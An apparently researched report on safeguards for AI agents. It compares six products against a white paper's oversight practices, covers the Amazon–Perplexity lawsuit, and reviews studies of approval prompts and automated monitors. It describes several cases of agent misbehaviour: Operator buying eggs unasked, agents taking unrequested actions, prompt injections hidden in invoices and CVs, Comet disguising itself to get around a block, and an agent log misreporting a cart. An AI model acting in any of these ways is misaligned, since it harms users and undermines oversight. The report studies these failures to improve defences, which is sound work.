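In April 2026, Anthropic explained its thinking on when agents should ask for approval. Users can still, for instance, let Claude read their calendar at any time but require it to ask before sending an invitation. On a task with dozens of steps, however, people tend to tune out repeated requests for approval. Anthropic addressed this with Plan Mode in Claude Code, which lets users review and edit the whole plan before the agent starts. It found that users mostly wanted to judge the plan rather than each step.

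There is also some evidence that automatic approval prevents harm in practice. Anthropic had a model grade Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with automatic approval. Users had chosen their own modes, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap, but the result counts against the assumption that asking the user is always safer.

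Automatic approval therefore serves the framework's aim of protecting against attacks, and probably does so better than asking the user to approve each action. A classifier can check every action for hours without the lapses in attention a user would have, and the user can't see most hidden instructions.

The case is weaker on human control, because a classifier's approval can't replace the user's when only the user knows what they want. The browser extension keeps a person involved in some high-stakes actions, such as granting another service access to an account. But the classifier can now approve sending a message, which may be just as hard to undo. Anthropic advises users to supervise closely when Claude sends messages in their name, or to switch back to manual approval. Given that advice, the extension should by default ask users to confirm these messages before it sends them.

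Two other changes fit badly with the April account. Anthropic wrote then that it trains Claude to pause when a request is ambiguous, and that Claude checks in about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. Yet automatic approval in Claude Code nudges the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. In the browser, the older side panel let users approve a plan that listed the websites Claude would visit and the approach it would take. The newer panel, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Cowork agent, starts work without presenting a plan for approval, even in manual mode. Restoring plan approval would give users back some control and add one interruption per task.

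## How the products compare, practice by practice

The table compares six product lines at launch with the seven practices in OpenAI's white paper. Companies changed the controls on these agents so often that a fair comparison needs a fixed date. ChatGPT agent represents the line that later included Atlas. Copilot Studio represents Microsoft's agents as of March 2025, when its autonomous agents became generally available. Two practices have two rows each because a product can ask for approval without ever timing out, and can have a stop button without a plan for what happens afterwards.

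| Practice | Claude computer use | Project Mariner | Operator | ChatGPT agent | Copilot Studio | Claude for Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Evidence of suitability for the task | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Left to others | Not documented |
| 2a. Limits and approval | Left to others | Built in | Built in | Built in | Left to others | Built in |
| 2b. Periodic time-outs | Left to others | Partial | Partial | Partial | Not documented | Partial |
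| 3. Cautious default behaviour | Not documented | Not documented | Partial | Partial | Left to others | Not documented |
| 4. Legibility | Left to others | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| 5. Automatic monitoring | Partial | Not documented | Built in | Built in | Not documented | Partial |
| 6. Attributability | Left to others | Not documented | Not documented | Partial | Not documented | Not documented |
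| 7a. A way to stop the agent | Left to others | Partial | Built in | Built in | Partial | Partial |
| 7b. A prepared fallback after stopping | Left to others | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |

"Built in" means the company described the control as part of the product. "Partial" means the control covers only some situations or some of what the white paper recommends. "Left to others" means another party, such as an outside developer, runs the part of the system where the control belongs. "Not documented" means the company didn't mention the control in its descriptions of the launch version.

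The marks don't measure how well a control worked. Operator gets "built in" for approval even though it bought a columnist's eggs without asking.

For attributability, the white paper recommends an identifier for the agent itself. A user's login doesn't show whether the user or the agent is clicking, so logins don't count, and neither do the maker's credentials that Copilot Studio's agents use. This was the hardest row to mark, because a shop knows whose account an agent is using, which arguably makes the agent traceable already.

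Operator has the strongest case for a higher mark on suitability, because OpenAI counted the agent's mistakes on 100 sample tasks. However, results from 100 assorted tasks don't show how reliable the agent is at the specific task a user needs. The attack tests that Anthropic published for Claude for Chrome don't count toward suitability, because an agent that resists every attack can still book the wrong flight.

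Mariner and Claude for Chrome may deserve higher marks for letting users stop them. Both probably had an ordinary stop button at launch, but their makers clearly described only narrower controls. Mariner couldn't act once the user left its tab, and users of Claude for Chrome could withdraw its access to a website.

For default behaviour, OpenAI gets "partial" because it trained its models to ask before consequential steps but didn't describe what they would do with a vague request, which is the white paper's main concern.

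### What missing documentation can show

Sixteen of the table's 54 cells are marked "not documented". The AI Agent Index, a public database of agents and their safety features, has the same kind of gaps on a larger scale.

The first edition of *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) documented 67 systems as they stood at the end of 2024. The researchers looked for candidates in web searches, academic papers and benchmark leaderboards. To qualify, a system had to pursue goals over several steps, without detailed instructions and with little human involvement. It also generally had to be in use as a product or available as open-source software, but the researchers made exceptions for systems, including Mariner, that leading companies had announced but not yet released.

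In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) covered fewer systems in more depth. They used AI research tools to find 95 candidates and kept 30. Each agent had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own, change things outside the chat, and handle a range of tasks without specialist setup. It also needed some sign of importance, such as 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. Seven of the researchers filled in the fields from public information, each handling certain kinds of field for all the agents, and a second person checked every entry. They didn't test the agents' behaviour.

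| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 67 | 30 |
| Fields per system | 33 | 45 |
| Developers that responded | 36% | 23% |
| Safety policy or framework | 13 systems (19%) | 15 systems (50%) |
| Published internal safety results | 5 systems (7%) | 5 systems (17%) |
| Documented outside testing | 6 systems (9%) | 3 systems (10%) |

The table does not reliably show that companies became more open about safety policies or less willing to answer questions, because the two editions covered different mixes of developers. The first included 18 academic projects, while the second favoured large companies, which are more likely to have a published policy. Staufer and colleagues think the academics also explain the first edition's higher response rate, because many of them replied. The companies in the second edition had four weeks to correct their entries, and only four of the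 30 entries drew substantive comments.

Both editions show that public information about safety is scarce. Staufer and colleagues found none for 135 of the 240 safety entries, and only Claude Code had information in all eight safety fields. Only ChatGPT agent, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had system cards for the agent itself rather than for the underlying model.

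A product may have had safeguards that the AI Agent Index didn't record. The first edition lists the guardrails of Google's Mariner prototype as "Unknown", although Google had announced the active-tab rule and purchase confirmations the day it introduced Mariner. It also lists "None" for safety evaluations. Casper and colleagues used both words when they couldn't find any information, so "None" didn't mean that Google had done no testing. The second edition uses "None found" for missing information and "None" only for confirmed absences.

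An entry can also make a product look better tested than it was. For Claude computer use, the AI Agent Index lists outside testing by the US and UK institutes and by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. But the institutes had tested only the underlying model, not computer use.

Companies may have good reasons for not disclosing more. Microsoft's testers found that attackers can plan around an approval rule once they know what triggers it, so a company might prefer not to publish the details of its monitor. Casper and colleagues didn't turn the index into a scorecard, partly because they worried that developers might publish perfunctory policies just to fill in the fields.

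The more detail a company published about a product's safeguards, the more likely it is that a safeguard it didn't mention was missing. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent describes confirmations, refusals, monitors and network limits in detail, so OpenAI would probably have mentioned a prepared fallback for interrupted tasks if the agent had one. Google introduced Mariner as an early prototype in an announcement about a new model, so the lack of any mention of a monitor is much weaker evidence that Mariner didn't have one.

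### Approval was common, but time-outs were not

Four of the six products had user approval built in. In all four, the company ran the interface and could expect a user to be there to respond. Developers using Claude computer use and makers using Copilot Studio had to arrange approval themselves.

Agents usually asked for the user's approval only before certain actions. Staufer and colleagues found that four browser agents asked only at high-risk steps such as signing in or paying, while three coding agents asked before editing files or running commands. They found no comparable step in Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity. Once a user gave Comet a task, it worked on its own, and the user couldn't easily redirect it until it finished.

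The table is weaker evidence that stop buttons were common, since only Operator and ChatGPT agent get full marks. The index is better evidence, because 20 of its 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four others had none, even though they could run by themselves. On some business platforms, the only option was to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment. Blocking event triggers in Copilot Studio is similarly crude, because it prevents agents from starting and isn't designed to halt one bad run.

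On suitability, four products came with some published measure of how well the agent or its model performed. These were mostly general benchmark scores or tests of particular safeguards, but suitability in the white paper is about whether the agent can do a specific job. A company that wants an agent to enter invoices would learn little from a score that combines spreadsheets, image editing and web searches. It would have to run its own trial, which is also among the white paper's expectations for deployers and users.

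None of the products had the periodic time-out that the white paper describes, in which the agent stops at intervals until a person reviews its work. The four "partial" marks are for rules that stopped the agent when the user looked away or changed tabs. Google and Anthropic soon dropped these rules, and OpenAI no longer documents them for its cloud browser. They were stricter than a periodic review because the user had to watch constantly. A pause every half hour, with a summary of what the agent had done, would have let people leave the screen while keeping some supervision.

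No company documented a prepared fallback. Asking for approval just before a purchase or a message reduces the need for one, because an agent stopped at that point may leave nothing worse than unpurchased items in a basket. Such approval doesn't help in the white paper's example, where an agent is stopped after sending only some of the meeting invitations, and the companies don't appear to have made much progress on that problem.

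### Telling an agent from its user

Most browser agents act through the user's own accounts rather than carrying the identifier the white paper proposed, and website operators often can't tell that the clicks come from software.

Besides the account, a website can look at the visitor's network address and user-agent string, a short label that identifies the browser and its version. Any program can send Chrome's label. Staufer and colleagues found that seven of the 30 agents published a stable label and a range of network addresses, so a site could check one against the other. Six used labels like Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses, which made them look like ordinary visitors. For 21 agents, the researchers found no default practice of telling users or third parties that they were dealing with AI.

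ChatGPT agent was the only one that signed its web requests. It signs each request with a private key that OpenAI holds. OpenAI publishes the matching public key, which websites use to check that the request came from ChatGPT agent. Someone who copies the agent's label can't produce the signature without the private key. This is close to what Shavit suggested in the 2024 talk. The index describes agents as they were at the end of 2025, so it doesn't establish whether signing was available at the July launch.

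OpenAI's signatures follow RFC 9421, a general-purpose internet standard for signing web messages. The standard sets out how to sign chosen parts of a request and how to check the result. Each application decides which parts to sign and how the recipient finds the right key, so a shop benefits only if it has set up its website to look for OpenAI's signatures.

ChatGPT agent gets only "partial" because this kind of signature identifies the product, not the person using it. If the user is signed in, the shop can trace the account to a customer and tell from the signature that OpenAI's agent is acting, which is most of what the white paper recommends. But if a criminal uses the agent on a site that requires no account, the victim would know to contact OpenAI but would depend on the company to find the user.

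Signing requests is also easier for some products than others. ChatGPT agent works in a browser that OpenAI hosts, so the private key can stay on OpenAI's computers. An agent in the user's own browser, such as Claude for Chrome, sends its requests from the user's computer. If the developer put a shared key there, someone could extract it and impersonate the agent. The developer could issue separate keys or sign each request remotely, but either would take more work.

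Identity is still unresolved in official guidance. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a companion report on agents that includes traceable identity among its ten principles.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

A shop that can recognise an agent can also turn it away, so an agent company may lose business by identifying its agent. This conflict is central to Amazon's lawsuit over Comet.

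In October 2025, Amazon's lawyer accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*). Amazon says it noticed the agent in its shop that August, asked Perplexity to identify it, and blocked it when Perplexity refused, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block. Kaba argued that Amazon needed to recognise agents to protect customers' data, and pointed to reports that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection. Kaba also complained that Comet made shopping worse, for example by not offering to add an item to an existing delivery.

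Perplexity called the lawsuit a competitive tactic, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. It has also argued that an AI assistant fetching something for a user is no different from a human assistant doing so.

Amazon's terms make Perplexity's reluctance easier to understand. They require agents to identify themselves and limit them to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). If Comet had followed both rules, it couldn't have used a customer's account to buy anything.

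Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026, a district judge issued a preliminary injunction to keep Comet out while the case continued, reasoning that Comet had its users' permission to enter their accounts but also needed Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit appeals court put the order on hold before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

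On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the decision depended on how Comet works. The assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court therefore concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose people to criminal liability simply for using an AI browser.

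The court kept its ruling narrow, writing, “We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI” (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to Yona. The court refused on 10 September, leaving the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Before the appeal was decided, the district court set a trial for 27 September 2027, according to MLex's *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date*.

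No court has settled whether a shopping agent must identify itself. The Ninth Circuit decided who was accessing Amazon's computers under two hacking laws. Amazon might still win on other grounds, such as breach of contract. Ropes & Gray give the example of hiQ, which collected public data from LinkedIn. The company won an important ruling under the same federal hacking law, but a court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages against it. Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, pointed out that Amazon might also pursue Perplexity's users for breaking terms they had never read.

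The ruling may also discourage designs that make agents easy to identify. Ropes & Gray advises that an agent is less likely to raise hacking-law concerns if the user's own device contacts the website. Signing is simplest in a hosted browser, but a company that follows this advice would move its agent out of one.

Amazon has a good case for knowing when an agent is shopping. A shop that knows this can ask the customer to confirm an odd order, and the white paper suggested that a third party could demand identification where money is at stake. Amazon's case for excluding every agent it recognises is weaker, particularly if the customer chose the agent and Amazon would prefer them to use its own shopping pages. Agent companies would have less reason to hide their agents if identifying them didn't automatically get them banned.

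### Why the products differ from the guidance

The table most clearly supports an explanation based on product type. All nine "left to others" marks belong to Claude computer use and Copilot Studio, which are for people building their own agents. Staufer and colleagues similarly found that consumer agents were more likely to have built-in guardrails, while platforms for building agents were more likely to offer optional ones. Product type explains who has to add a control, but the platform's maker is still responsible for making it easy to add.

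Usability explains many of the changes after launch. The white paper warned that limits on an agent must be balanced against its usefulness, and companies have since said much the same about their products. Anthropic wanted people to be able to start a long task and walk away, which was also the appeal of running ten Mariner tasks at once. There is also evidence of demand, such as complaints when ChatGPT Work couldn't sign in to websites. But usability can't explain every gap, because keeping a ledger or signing requests needn't interrupt anyone.

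Better models justify some of the loosened controls. Anthropic has the strongest evidence, because attacks on its browser agent were succeeding much less often by the time it made automatic approval the agent's default. OpenAI has published no comparable evidence for replacing watch mode. Better models also don't explain why some controls were missing at launch, when the agents were still unreliable.

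The guidance also became outdated in places. Companies put much of their effort into defences against hijacking, which the white paper had left out. The Singapore principles of 2026 include resilience against attackers, along with several ideas also found in the white paper, such as interruptibility and legibility. The white paper's advice on approval suits an agent with a user nearby better than one that starts when an email arrives. Departing from outdated advice shouldn't count as carelessness, but that doesn't excuse leaving out fallbacks or identifiers, which are at least as useful now as they were in 2023.

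The evidence that competition weakened safeguards is mostly indirect. Three companies introduced similar agents between October 2024 and January 2025, and each had an obvious reason not to fall behind, but none has said it dropped a safeguard because of a rival. Shavit and colleagues predicted that price competition would reduce monitoring. That prediction has little support so far, since Google and Anthropic have both added monitors to their browser agents. They may still be choosing cheaper monitors than they otherwise would, which outsiders couldn't easily detect.

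Competition is a more convincing explanation for the lack of identification. A large shop may block an agent that identifies itself, while one that looks like Chrome can keep buying. OpenAI signed ChatGPT agent's requests anyway, so a company can resist this pressure. But a company that follows OpenAI's example could lose customers to one that doesn't, unless shops agree to admit agents that identify themselves or the law requires every agent to do so.

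## Whether people catch errors when asked to approve

In 2023 Shavit and colleagues left open how to keep approval from becoming a "rubber stamp", but four of the six products compared still launched with built-in approval. A confirmation prompt protects the user only if the agent asks before the action that matters, the user understands what the action will do, and the user is willing and able to refuse it. Operator failed the first condition when it bought eggs for a columnist without asking. But even an agent that always asks can do harm if its user approves everything, and experiments from 2026 suggest that many users approve almost everything.

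### What acceptance rates can show

The largest set of usage data comes from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how the habits of users who signed up after 19 September 2025 changed with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns (unbroken stretches of work), compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions.

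Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent: beginners check each action beforehand, while experienced users step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but many interruptions have little to do with safety. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32 per cent, the user was supplying technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Manual approval was also the default at the time, so part of the rise in automatic approval may come from users finding the setting. The data cover only one product for programmers, who may supervise an agent differently from someone using one to order groceries.

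People who still see the prompts nearly always accept them. Anthropic put the share at 93 per cent in March 2026 and 97 per cent in August, and concluded that many users were clicking through by reflex. They may be, but the rate alone can't show it, because a careful user with a well-behaved agent would also accept nearly every request. If ten of an agent's 1,000 requests are dangerous, a user who reads them all and refuses those ten will accept 99 per cent, while one who reads none of them will accept 100 per cent.

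Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they do refuse when they have something to judge, although they may often just prefer a different approach. Its figures also show that by June 2026, 62 per cent of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

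### One dangerous command among many

A better test is to plant a request that people should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command (approving it had no effect). Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. Anthropic's monitor blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

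The testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, a drop consistent with fatigue. But even early in a session, they missed about five in six. Showing people fewer prompts would therefore have limited benefit unless the remaining prompts also became easier to judge.

Several limitations weaken the result somewhat. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a destructive command. Anthropic was about to make the monitor the default, so it had an interest in a good result, and blatantly dangerous commands are a fairly easy test. An earlier version of the monitor missed 17 per cent of real cases in which Claude had overstepped. Still, these limitations seem unlikely to explain all of a 75-percentage-point gap.

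### When to ask

Most products use the type of action to decide when to ask for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 survey, looked at 15 systems that pause for approval and found that most ask about every command or every call to an outside service. Some coding agents, such as OpenAI's Codex, can instead automatically approve actions inside a sandbox and ask only when an action would reach beyond it. This avoids many prompts in programming, but it would avoid fewer for a shopping agent, because almost everything useful it does affects somebody else's website.

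Asking users to confirm an agent's work partway through a task can save time. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 participants finished tasks 13.54 per cent faster when they could confirm at intermediate points, and 81 per cent preferred this to confirming only at the end. A user who finds a mistake at step three doesn't have to redo the later steps that depend on it. But this result is about efficiency and doesn't show that people catch dangerous actions more often this way.

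Asking before the agent starts may prevent more harm. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four arrangements. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the arrangements that used plans, but the plans didn't help people nearly as much in stopping a problematic action once it was visible. Plans seem to work mainly by preventing problematic actions, so it still makes sense to have another control for stopping the ones that occur. The finding also counts against Anthropic's decision to drop plan approval from the newer version of its browser panel.

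### What the prompt leaves out

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to the auditor. A hidden instruction in one supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so even a user who reads the request carefully will probably approve it.

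In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) used cases like this to test what a prompt should contain. They divided 80 volunteers among four designs and gave each person 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
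| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence (for example, that the attachment contains raw invoice rows) may have helped further, but the difference between the last two designs is small and could be due to chance. The fuller prompts also took about twice as long to answer as the short description, and participants found them much more demanding. The extra time and effort are reasonable for a few important decisions, but most people wouldn't accept them a hundred times a day.

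Uninformative prompts also appear in reports of real accidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script can contain anything. These reports can't show how often approval fails, since people rarely report an accident that a prompt prevented.

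A clearer display can also make people too confident. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, redesigned the record of actions in Microsoft's Magentic-UI. The new version listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Twelve employees of a large technology company used both versions to judge whether the agent's answers were correct. They found errors faster with the new version, but their accuracy barely changed (77 per cent, up from 73). When they missed an error, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new version, compared with 3.6 with the old one. The sample is too small to settle the matter, but the new version's green ticks could plausibly make people overconfident, especially since they repeated the agent's own mistakes.

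In an earlier test by the same researchers, the agent logged that it had put three items in a shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two. Microsoft later advised describing an action from the actual command rather than from the agent's account of it, which would guard against this kind of error.

Warnings help people notice a hijacked agent, but most still miss it. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks using agents that an attacker had manipulated, such as choosing the best job candidate when one CV contained a hidden instruction. Afterwards they asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted "unsure" as noticing. With a single disclaimer at the start, 8.6 per cent noticed. The rate was 20 per cent with a reminder beside every response, and 25 per cent with an alert that interrupted the work when the agent's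 output was suspicious. The paper gives inconsistent group sizes (about 100 each in the design, but 183, 60 and 60 in the results), so the differences between the warnings are less certain than the low overall rates.

### Saying no

Users may understand an approval request and still approve an action they should reject. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 Americans from outside the software industry, who resemble a browser agent's customers more than programmers do. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

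| Who decided | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model first, then the participant for the actions it flagged | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The participant's own rules, set in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Surprisingly, people who wrote their own rules did worst. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, but then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, so the setting gave them little protection.

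Fewer prompts didn't make people more likely to refuse, either. The model flagged all seven unrequested actions and cut the number of prompts almost in half, yet participants blocked slightly fewer of those actions than people who were prompted every time. The sessions were short, so fatigue may not have had time to build up.

Some of these approvals weren't really mistakes. When participants decided on every action, 88 per cent approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome. They refused about 68 per cent of the other unrequested actions. No one in the study was spending their own money. Yan also added late recruits only to the group that wrote rules, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

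People refused far more often in Yan's study and the invoice study than in Anthropic's experiment, perhaps because bad requests were more common. Seven of Yan's 18 actions were unrequested, and half of the requests in the invoice study were unsafe, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command per session. The studies differ in many other ways, but if rarity matters, real users will do worse than people do in most laboratory studies, because most of a good agent's requests are fine.

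For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about how they answer permission requests. How closely practitioners checked the requests varied with the risk, their trust in the agent and how much time they had. The paper recommends that products not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may reflect fatigue. It also recommends letting users reject a whole approach. If they can reject only a single command, the agent may try another that does the same thing.

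A user's ability to refuse also depends on what the company provides. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues that people need knowledge of the system, a view of its actions, control over it and time to intervene. It argues that companies often rely on users for safety without providing these, and warns that users may become "liability sponges". Google's help page for auto browse comes close to this when it makes users responsible for unexpected purchases by an agent that works while they read something else.

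### Takeover and watch mode

Takeover and watch mode ask different things of the user.

| Condition | Confirmation | Takeover | Watch mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| The control starts at the right moment | The system must recognise the action | The system must recognise the step, unless the user steps in first | The system only has to recognise a sensitive site |
| The user understands the action | Depends on what the prompt says | The user sees the real page, but perhaps not the earlier steps | The user sees each step, but may not know which one matters |
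| The user can refuse | One click, and habit favours yes | Doing nothing is enough | The user must interrupt in time |

Takeover has a clear advantage in the last row, because finishing a checkout by accident is harder than approving a prompt without reading it. But it can't show the user what the agent did earlier. In the invoice example, a user who took over and pressed "Send" would still send the wrong file. The advantage is also inferred from how the controls work, since the experiments by Hossain and by Yan tested only prompts and rules.

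*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) bears more directly on watch mode. It tested people's resistance to dark patterns, which are page designs that manipulate visitors, for example by hiding terms or preselecting a costly option. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for one when supervising an agent. But they concentrated on the agent's chosen path and became less aware of the rest of the page. They also had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its live actions, both of which Operator also showed. Watch mode can keep a person at the screen, but they may still miss a dark pattern outside the agent's path, such as a pre-ticked box.

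### Should a monitor approve instead?

Anthropic (2026) told the US standards agency NIST in March that requiring a person to approve every action removes much of an agent's benefit. It said people should set the direction, review the results and intervene when something goes wrong. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that they already did much of this. The developers set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed what it produced. Removing most permission prompts would not prevent any of these four practices.

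*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who tires, and finds that sending them too many actions can make the system less safe. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests, as Microsoft's testers did. In Anthropic's experiment, the monitor's block rate stayed flat however long the session lasted. The monitor blocked 800 commands that the experiment's testers approved, while the testers blocked only six that it allowed. Blocking every command that either refused would have raised the monitor's success rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, so the human check added almost nothing against blatant dangers.

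The monitor still let 116 of those 1,053 commands through, and its mistakes may be more dangerous than a person's. Users differ in what they miss, but they all rely on the same classifier, so an attacker who finds a way past it can keep using that method. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested prompt injection detectors on 38,675 pairs of malicious and harmless web pages, based mainly on injections from real sites. Even strong detectors flagged many harmless pages, and their accuracy varied with how the browser presented the page. Some models also followed injections that they could correctly identify, so something outside the agent has to be able to stop the action.

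A monitor may also misread a situation in the same way as the agent it checks. Claude Code's classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6 at its launch in March 2026, so one Claude model was checking another. The classifier also doesn't see what the agent has read. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or invented it, though the person who started the job might know immediately.

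Basing the monitor on records of what happened can reduce this dependence. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files went into which other files, without reading the agent's account of its work. It detected 89.2 per cent of 120 violations in their tests. When it could also block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent. It would have caught the invoice file because it tracks where the rows came from.

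The hardest objection to answer is that users who never see the requests lose track of what their agent is doing. They can review the results, but people aren't very good at that either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent that sometimes left a defect the standard checks didn't catch. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects. In 79 per cent of the failures, they rated their confidence in the faulty code at four or five out of five.

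A visible failure made participants more alert, but apparently not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects on tasks that came directly after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when one trouble-free task came in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest a problem for automatic approval, because users have little reason to look closely if a monitor stops most failures before they see them.

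Participants spent almost 11 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and less than six on those where they missed it. This difference does not show that the minimum review times Shavit and colleagues suggested would help, because nobody made these participants wait, and people who find a defect need time to fix it. People forced to wait might approve later without checking more carefully.

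In Yan's study the model flagged every unrequested action, and participants approved 46 per cent of them. A monitor that only refers suspicious actions to the user stops only the actions the user refuses. A monitor that blocks actions itself can stop an agent from sending private files to a stranger, but it can't determine whether a particular traveller wants a $25 lounge pass. It makes sense to let the monitor block actions like the file transfer outright and to save confirmation prompts for choices like the lounge pass, with the price and the original request on the same screen.
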